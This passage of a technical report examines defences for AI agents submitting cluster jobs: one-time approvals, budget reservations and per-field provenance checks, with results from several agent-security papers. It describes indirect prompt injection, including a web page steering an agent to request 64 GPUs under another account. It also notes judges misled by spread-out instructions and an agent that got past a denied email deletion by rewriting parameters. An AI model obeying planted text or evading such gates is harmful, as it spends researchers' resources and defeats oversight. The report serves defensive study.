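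These rates apply only after something has gone wrong. If a laboratory submits 10,000 jobs a year and loses one reply in a thousand, it has ten uncertain jobs. At 58 percent, about six of them would run twice, a small loss at $40 each. An outage that lost 200 replies in an hour would be more serious, causing about 116 duplicates. The rate on a cluster could be quite different, because the actions in the test were not computing jobs and an agent that can list the queue may check it before resubmitting.

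The team also compared several controls on 282 scripted workflows. One of them, SUDP, issues a grant that can be used only once and only for one exact operation, like the token in the $40 example.

| Control | Lets through unauthorized actions | Lets through changed parameters | Issues a second approval for one decision | Lets one approval run twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | Always | Always | Always |
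| Authority check alone | Never | Always | Always | Always |
| SUDP | Never | Never | Always | Never |
| Authority check with CapLease | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Server Ledger | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Three other published systems, which check whether an action is permitted, let through between 1 and 11 percent of the unauthorized actions and never refused a second approval. They were built to solve a different problem, so these results are not a criticism of them.

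The last row is the most useful for a laboratory that wants to build something similar. CapLease gives the agent's side a signed copy of the record, while Server Ledger keeps everything in a central database and hands out only a reference. The two did equally well. The permanent record and the rule against a second one are what matter, so an ordinary database with a uniqueness rule would be enough. The prototype's own processing took 0.92 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the wait in a cluster's queue.

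In another test, the team killed and restarted the system 12,000 times, at twelve different points. No run was duplicated when the receiving service recognized repeated keys, but duplicates appeared when it didn't, as expected from the design.

Most of these zeros show that a database enforces its own rules. Recognizing that two requests mean the same thing is harder. In Slurm, for example, the time limits "120" and "2:00:00" both mean two hours. If the checker treats them as different actions, the repeat looks like a new request and the researcher may well approve it. Xu and colleagues tested 324 pairs of equivalent calls, and 13.9 percent were wrongly treated as different. Rules written for each tool cut this to 0.9 percent, or about three pairs. None of another 324 pairs with different effects was mistaken for the same action. A computing centre would have to write such rules for its own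 scheduler.

The system also relies on its administrators to label each tool correctly. When the team mislabelled tools with side effects as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 attack cases got through. A job-submission tool registered as read-only would bypass the check in the same way.

A refused agent needs to know the reason, or it may try something else. On 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 after a bare refusal, 37 when the refusal came with structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the reason to replan. For a duplicate job, the most helpful answer would be the number of the job already running.

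### Setting money aside before the job starts

CapLease would not stop three different jobs, each properly approved, from spending the same money. Preventing that requires a reservation, which is one of three stages in how Zhang's runtime handles budgets. First, a preflight test checks whether an operation would fit the budget at that moment, but doesn't set any of the budget aside. Just before the operation starts, a reservation sets aside the most it could use. Settlement then replaces the reservation with the amount the operation actually used.

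The preflight test is still worth having, because it can turn away a hopeless request before anyone spends time reviewing it. But the balance can change while a request is on hold, so only the reservation can admit a job. The rule is much the same as for Amazon Braket's spending limit:

spent + reserved + the job's maximum cost ≤ budget

Suppose a project has a budget of 100, has spent nothing, and receives three requests at the same moment, each with a maximum cost of 40.

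| Request | Without reservations | With reservations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 40 = 40, admitted | 0 + 0 + 40 = 40, admitted |
| B | 0 + 40 = 40, admitted | 0 + 40 + 40 = 80, admitted |
| C | 0 + 40 = 40, admitted | 0 + 80 + 40 = 120, not admitted |
| Most the project can spend | 120 | 80 |

Without reservations, the overspend grows with the number of requests. Ten of them could cost 400.

C may not have to wait for both A and B. If A finishes at a cost of 15, the sum for C is 15 + 40 + 40 = 95, and C can start. If A costs 25, the sum is 105, and C has to wait for B as well.

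The checker must test the rule and make the reservation in one indivisible step. If it does them separately, A, B and C can all pass the test before it has made a reservation for any of them, and the result is the same as in the left-hand column.

Agents can also start other agents. Zhang's runtime charges each process's use to the process itself and to every process above it. If A, B and C came from three helper agents with a limit of 40 each, each would be within its helper's limit, but the parent's budget of 100 would still stop the third.

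The rule keeps spending within the budget only if no job can exceed its maximum. A time limit or a fixed price per shot can ensure this, but a cloud server's hourly price can't, because it leaves out data transfer. Zhang's runtime counts things like model tokens, tool calls, processor time and bytes, but not money, so a site with a cloud bill would have to add prices.

runcycles, a project that publishes a protocol for agents' budgets, uses the same pattern of reserving first and recording the actual cost afterwards. In its protocol, sending the final cost twice has the same effect as sending it once. Otherwise a lost reply at this stage could turn a cost of 25 into 50 in the accounts. The protocol has no command for creating a budget or adding money to one, so an agent that uses it can't raise its own limit that way.

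A project needs both the count of runs and the reservation. A budget check alone would let a $40 job run twice on a $100 budget, and an approval for ten runs of that job would allow $400 of spending if nothing checked the total. The system should also record the use of the approval and the reservation together. If it crashed after using up the approval but before reserving the money, the researcher would have to approve the job again, even though it had never run. Zhang's runtime can write the use of a permission, the reservation and the intended action to its database in a single transaction, so a crash leaves either all three recorded or none.

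### Unknown outcomes and idle budget

When a reply gets lost, the system can't determine whether to settle the reservation or release it. Suppose A's reply is lost. If the checker releases A's 40, it will admit B and C, and the project can spend 120 if A was running all along. If the checker keeps the 40, it will admit B and refuse C, and the project will stay within its budget whatever happened to A.

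Zhang's runtime cautiously charges the maximum for an operation whose outcome is unknown, and does not repeat the operation automatically until it has evidence of what happened the first time. As a result, some of the budget is lost to jobs that never ran. After two such failures, 80 of the 100 would be gone, and no further job of 40 could start. A person or program has to look up the missing jobs in the provider's records and correct the accounts. That search is easy if the provider stores the run's key with the job.

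Reserving the maximum also leaves money idle when nothing goes wrong. Researchers tend to ask for more time than they need, because a scheduler kills a job that runs over. If jobs with a maximum of 40 usually cost 10, the project can run only two at a time on its budget of 100. Together they cost 20, and the other 80 sits unused until they finish. Settlement then returns whatever was reserved but not spent, but other jobs have to wait until then.

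A better estimate from a trial run would free some of this money. With a maximum of 15, six jobs fit at once (6 × 15 = 90), although Slurm would kill any job that needed more.

A site could also reserve less than the maximum and accept some risk. If it sets aside 20 for each job, five can run together. They would usually cost 50 but could cost 200. That risk may be reasonable for an allocation on the university's own cluster, where overspending means having to explain it to the computing centre. It is not reasonable for an agent with a credit card, because the worst case can happen, as the $50,000 loop showed.

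### What the tests of Agent libOS cover

Zhang's tests provide more evidence about crashes than about budgets. In one test, worker processes crashed at six points before, during and after a call to an outside service, while a separate log recorded every call the service received. Each case passed only if the log showed at most one call after the restart and the runtime flagged any work whose outcome was unknown. All six passed. In another test, the runtime restarted with 100,000 past operations on record, 1,000 of them unfinished, and dealt with all 1,000.

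The runtime also did well in a small test with a real language model, which attempted four kinds of task three times each. One task was to give a customer a partial refund through a website, after a restart and a change to the agent's instructions, without paying twice. All 12 runs succeeded, and none repeated an outside action. With so few runs, the Wilson upper bound on the rate of either failures or repeated actions is 3.84 ÷ (12 + 3.84), or about 24 percent. All the runs used the same model.

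In the scripted safety tests, a plain wrapper around the agent's tools let through 20 unauthorized effects. A wrapper that added confirmation prompts also let through 20, because the scripted answers approved them. The full runtime let through none. Zhang built the wrappers to be simple, so the comparison shows the effect of the parts they lack, not how a good commercial product would perform. An earlier version of the runtime, tested on 27 tasks, refused 7.0 percent of the effects it should have allowed, because three attempts needed permissions that nobody had set up in advance.

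None of these experiments tests the budget reservation on its own. A direct test would need few resources: send A, B and C at the same moment, thousands of times, with crashes at random points, and check that the total never passes 100. It should also record how often C had to wait even though the money would have been enough, because a laboratory would notice that delay every day.

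## Tracing who or what supplied each part of a request

A job can match its approved files and fit its budget and still contain values that the researcher never chose. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to run a half-hour test of train.py on one GPU, under the account vision-test. While preparing the job, the agent reads a web page about the training library. Somebody has written there that the program needs 64 GPUs and belongs under a larger account, vision-main. The agent copies both values into its request:

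Requested by the researcher: 1 GPU × 0.5 hours = 0.5 GPU-hours

Submitted by the agent: 64 GPUs × 0.5 hours = 32 GPU-hours

The researcher belongs to both projects, and vision-main has thousands of GPU-hours left. Slurm therefore accepts the user, the account and the GPU-hours requested, and the digest of train.py is correct. The only problem is that two fields came from the wrong source. Slurm can't detect this, because it receives the number 64 without any record of where it came from. The check has to run on the agent's side, where software can record what the agent has read.

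An attacker may have planted the text, an attack security researchers call indirect prompt injection, or the text may be honest advice for people who train the full model. A check on origin doesn't have to distinguish the two, because the page had no authority over the choice of account in either case.

### Labels for values instead of whole requests

An agent has to read web pages to be useful, so a checker can't deny every request that a page has influenced. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarizes a web page and emails the summary to the user's boss. The page should determine the email's text but never its recipient. A rule that treats the email as a single unit must either block this useful task or let the page change who receives the email.

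Their system, PACT, gives each value a level of trust and each field a minimum level. From highest to lowest, the levels are trusted constants, the user's instructions, tool outputs and external content. When the agent combines values, the result gets the lowest level among them:

trust(combined) = min(trust(a), trust(b))

Suppose the agent writes itself a note that mixes the researcher's instructions with advice from the web page. The whole note counts as external content, so copying the number 64 from it doesn't make 64 the researcher's choice. The researcher did choose the half-hour limit, but the agent would have to copy it from the original message, not the note, for it to count as the researcher's choice.

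### The 64-GPU request, field by field

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes a system called CXI that checks the source of each protected field just before an action takes effect. CXI uses four labels:

| Label | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted state | The user's goal, the policy and genuine approvals | The researcher's message and the site's defaults |
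| Writable context | Anything an attacker could write or influence | The web page |
| Typed release | A value from writable context that trusted code has validated for one field | None yet |
| Opaque data | Copied text that has no authority | A quotation from the page in the job's comment |

CXI accepts a protected field only if every source that influenced it was allowed to, and at least one of those sources authorizes the actual value. If the source is unknown or out of date, CXI rejects the field.

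A page can influence a request even if the agent copies no text from it. Suppose the page had recommended "your largest account" without naming it, and the agent had looked up the name in Slurm. The name would come from a trusted list, but CXI would still treat the account as writable context because the page led the agent to choose it.

The kinds of action that Santos-Grueiro lists, such as file writes, shell commands and changes to a code repository, don't include job submission as a separate category. A computing centre would have to write its own policy. Under one that protects every field affecting the job, the example would come out like this:

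| Field | Value | What influenced it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Submit one job | Researcher | Accept |
| Program | train.py | Researcher | Accept if the digest matches |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | Researcher | Accept |
| Partition | The site's default | Site policy | Accept |
| GPUs | 64 | Web page | Reject |
| Account | vision-main | Web page | Reject |
| Memory | 26 GB | The agent's estimate, made after reading the page | Reject |
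| Comment | A sentence from the page | Web page | Accept as opaque data |

A single rejected field stops the job. The agent could then use the researcher's message to correct the GPU and account fields, but the message contains nothing about memory.

A typed release can let a useful value through. If the researcher had told the agent to follow the page's advice on GPUs, trusted code could check that the number is between 1 and 4 and release it only for the GPU count field. The code would refuse 64 and release 2, but the agent couldn't use that release to choose the account or the number of nodes.

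The decision to submit also needs authority. If the agent tries to resubmit the job five times because of a sentence on the page, CXI should refuse the extra submissions even if every field is correct. CXI requires a separate permission for each action, with limits on retries, and uses up that permission before the action runs.

### How a checker learns where a value came from

Language models don't attach sources to the values they write. CXI therefore controls what information the model can access when it fills in a protected field. One model reads the web page and passes on only structured facts and references to copied text. A separate step fills in the number of GPUs, using only trusted information and any value that trusted code has released for that field. This step can't copy 64 from the page because it never receives the page. A laboratory that runs its own model can also block the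 model's internal access to the page's text while it generates the field.

PACT instead works out the source afterwards. It looks for matching text, applies rules for common transformations and uses a language model for the rest. In Fan and colleagues' tests on 20 real MCP tools, PACT identified the correct source 77.4 percent of the time and the correct role for a field 87.1 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error were independent, both labels would be right for about 67 percent of fields. PACT chooses the less trusted label when a label is uncertain, so many of these errors should block legitimate requests rather than let attacks through.

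In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a system that only required well-formed requests let untrusted text fill protected fields in all 192 cases. CXI prevented this in every case and still admitted the legitimate actions.

Other tests measured how often models propose such actions before any check. When four openly available models had to choose between a permitted action and a forbidden one based on untrusted text, they chose the forbidden one in 196 of 300 adversarial cases. A prompt explaining the field rules reduced this to 67. Commercial models chose it in 85 of 400 cases without the prompt and in none with it. The tests deliberately included a forbidden option, so the rates don't predict how often an agent would copy values from an ordinary web page.

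In 400 live coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized action, and agents completed 231 of the tasks safely. The other 169 divide as follows:

- In 73, the system couldn't read the model's output.
- In 61, the output was readable but the action had no authorization for its effect.
- In 35, the authorized action ran but didn't complete the task.

The check is most likely to have caused the 61. It may also have caused some of the 73, if CXI's required format is harder for models to produce. The 35 were probably ordinary mistakes, which a check on authority isn't meant to catch.

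Writing the policy also takes work. Santos-Grueiro's audit covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and 141 tests of the validating code. It initially found 18 problems, nine of them serious, including effects that nobody had classified and approvals in ordinary language. A computing centre would have to classify every sbatch option it lets an agent use.

### AgentCap: a permission for each request

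Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, replace an agent's session-long access with a new permission for each tool call. The agent states what it wants to do and why, and ordinary code checks seven conditions:

1. The system hasn't locked the agent out for earlier violations.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected values don't come only from untrusted text.
4. The policy allows this tool for the stated purpose.
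5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds permissions for any required earlier steps, such as looking up a balance.
7. The new permission doesn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading private data and sending messages outside.

If all seven hold, the agent receives a signed token for that action. In the sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway checks the token before the tool runs.

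The outcome of the 64-GPU request depends on the third condition. The agent could truthfully state "short test" as its purpose, but this proves little because the model supplies the statement. The token's budget limits the number of calls but not their cost, so a computing centre would still need reservations. It would also need a safeguard against duplicate jobs, since none of the seven conditions requires checking whether the agent has already received a token for the same work.

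AgentCap's source rule is more lenient than CXI's. It accepts a protected value that appears in trusted text, even if the agent also read it on a web page. This works well for bank account numbers, which rarely appear by coincidence, but less well for small numbers. If the researcher's message had mentioned that the images are 64 pixels wide, a simple text match could find that 64 and accept a request for 64 GPUs. A form with a separate box for each value would avoid this.

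Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks that try to cause direct harm or steal data, to which Suresh and Gao added 51 tests without attacks.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss of completed tasks when there was no attack |
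|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points, or 3 of 97 tasks |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points, or 7 of 97 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points, or 6 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points, or 3 of 51 |

Under attack, GPT-4o completed slightly more of the AgentDojo tasks with AgentCap (74.88 percent, up from 73.61) but fewer of the InjecAgent tasks (62.24 percent, down from 74.10). The remaining attacks targeted only the agent's written answer, used fields that the policy didn't protect, or arrived through an unlabelled source.

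The reduction in attacks is large enough to be convincing for these tasks. The estimate of lost useful work is less certain because it comes from a few tasks and a single run of each test. Suresh and Gao also consulted the task descriptions when they wrote the policies, although they didn't change the policies after seeing the results. A computing centre doesn't know what its researchers will ask for next month, so its policies would probably block more legitimate work.

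Neither collection focuses on computing jobs, and nobody has tested whether the results apply to them. The user normally supplies the one or two values that matter in a payment, but a computing job has many more, and the agent often has to work some of them out.

The trust score could make wrong denials more harmful. An agent starts at 0.8 and loses 30 percent of its score with each denial, so three denials leave it at 0.27 and lock it out. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money. One denial lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8, because each one closes only 1 percent of the gap to 1. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings, and the legitimate request in each trial went through. One request per trial is too few to show how often a wrongly denied agent would lose access.

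### Rules and model judges

A language model could judge each request instead. It might flag a "short test" that requests 64 GPUs, a mismatch that source labels wouldn't show. But it can misidentify where values came from.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on the values in tool calls. In one example, an agent used a correct vehicle ID from an earlier tool result, but all four judges rejected it because they weren't shown that result. When the testers hid the source of a correct value and left a wrong value visible, no judge did better than chance at telling the two apart, and some did worse. A judge given the web page but not the researcher's message might therefore rate a request for 64 GPUs above a request for one.

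Giving the judges the full history helped them check values from earlier steps, but not values that appear nowhere in it, such as a memory size the agent has calculated. The judges accepted more correct values when the input stated the expected value and why it was expected. For a computing job, that explanation should come from trusted code, because an agent could repeat a convincing reason from the web page.

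*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) combines rules with a judge. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, with the allowed source of each value. Ordinary code then checks every call against the list. If the agent needs an action that the list omits, an isolated judge decides whether to add it, and the code checks the new call before it runs.

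They compared this design with a judge on every call, using Llama 3.3 70B and a set of attacks that included planted instructions and false memories:

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Judge calls per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Judge on every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| Rules, with a judge for missing actions | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
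| Rules only | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |
| Rules and judge, without the checks on values | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |

The rules alone stopped slightly more attacks than the judge alone, but the agents' task completion rate was 6.2 points lower. Adding a judge for missing actions more than made up for this loss. Checking the values provided most of the protection, since attacks succeeded almost five times as often without those checks.

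The full design has only a small advantage over a judge on every call. The gap in successful attacks is 1.9 percentage points, or about 15 cases if the comparison used all 800 in the benchmark. Speed also matters less for computing jobs than for ordinary tool calls, because a few extra seconds are negligible when a job waits an hour in the queue. A computing centre could therefore run a judge on every submission, but it should still use rules to check the account and the number of GPUs, which code can compare exactly.

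Adding a judge creates the risk that attackers will mislead it. On long tasks where attackers spread their instructions over several records, 29.4 percent of attacks still succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max and 38.3 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues explain that such attacks can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so the judge may approve an overly broad permission. An agent that reads job logs and repairs failures overnight could face the same problem.

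### Values that the agent has to choose

The main objection to source rules is that agents legitimately choose many values themselves. The researcher in the example said nothing about memory, so the agent measured a peak of 21 GB in a short trial, added a quarter as a safety margin and asked for 26 GB. No trusted source contains the number 26, so a strict rule would deny this sensible request. Asking the researcher to specify every field would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

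Several designs let the policy leave some fields open. ToolFence can mark a value as free for the agent to choose. AuthGraph, a similar system described in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), can allow a value to come from any source. This suits the memory field, but a free field has no upper limit of its own, so text on the web page could lead the agent to request 2 TB. A site should also restrict the field to a range. With a maximum of 64 GB, the page could cause some memory to be wasted for half an hour but do little more harm.

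Trusted code could also calculate the value. ToolFence accepts a protected value from a named tool's output only if that exact value appears there. The trial's output contains 21, not 26, so the request would fail if the agent added the margin itself. A small tool that reads the measurement and returns 26 would solve this. PACT and CXI similarly allow trusted code to approve a value for one field.

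If neither method fits, the checker can hold the request and ask the researcher. It should show the source beside each unusual value, for example "64 GPUs, from a web page; you asked for 1", so that the researcher could answer in seconds.

How much useful work these rules block depends mostly on how strictly they treat unplanned steps. Two stricter systems appear in the published comparisons. CaMeL plans the task from the user's request before reading outside content and tracks all data through the plan. Progent generates limits on tools and their values. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them:

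| System | Test and model | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| AuthGraph | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 79% | 76% |
| AuthGraph | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 51% |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 7% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53% | 0% |

AgentDyn contains open-ended tasks, in which the agent finds out what to do next as it works. Repairing a failed job is more like these tasks than like paying a named person, so the last two rows are a reason not to fix every value in advance. AuthGraph avoids most of the loss by letting its planner extend the permissions during a task, within a list of allowed tools.

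The source check accounts for little of AuthGraph's loss in completed tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed it, completed tasks rose only from 76 to 77 percent, while successful attacks rose from 1 to 18 percent. ToolFence's results without its checks on values show the same pattern. This is good evidence that a system can check sources with little loss in completed tasks if it has an expected source to compare against.

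Results for the same system can differ between papers. Progent with GPT-4o completed 76 percent of AgentDojo tasks in Wang and colleagues' test but 68 percent in Suresh and Gao's. This gap is larger than the losses measured for ToolFence and AuthGraph, so a small difference between results from separate papers is weak evidence that one system is better.

Even with a good rule, poor labels can keep agents from completing tasks. With perfect labels, PACT completed every task and blocked every attack in a set of controlled tests. With automatic labels on AgentDojo, it still blocked every attack on the three strongest models, but agents completed only 38.1 to 46.4 percent of the tasks.

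Matching text is the simplest way to find a source, but it can block legitimate actions and miss ones it should block. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its text-matching gate denied at least one action in six of 11 harmless file tasks. Five of the eight denials came from agents legitimately reusing what they had read, though the team didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result. In another test, the gate denied an agent's request to delete emails permanently, but the agent got through by rewriting the parameters. A text-matching gate could similarly miss the 64 GPUs if the agent requested eight nodes with eight GPUs each, because the number 64 would not appear in the request. CXI would still reject the request, because the web page influenced both numbers.

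### When the permitted source is wrong

A source check can't detect a false value from a source that the policy trusts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a flight code must come from the flight search, so a false code passes if an attacker changes the flight database itself. In a test of 285 unauthorized actions, ToolFence's strictest settings let through five. All five came from one banking task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's.

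On a cluster, the researcher might tell the agent to follow the setup instructions on the laboratory's wiki, where a colleague left the settings for last year's largest run. The request would then take its 64 GPUs and its account from a source the researcher chose, and every label would be correct. A limit of four GPUs on test jobs would still stop the request.
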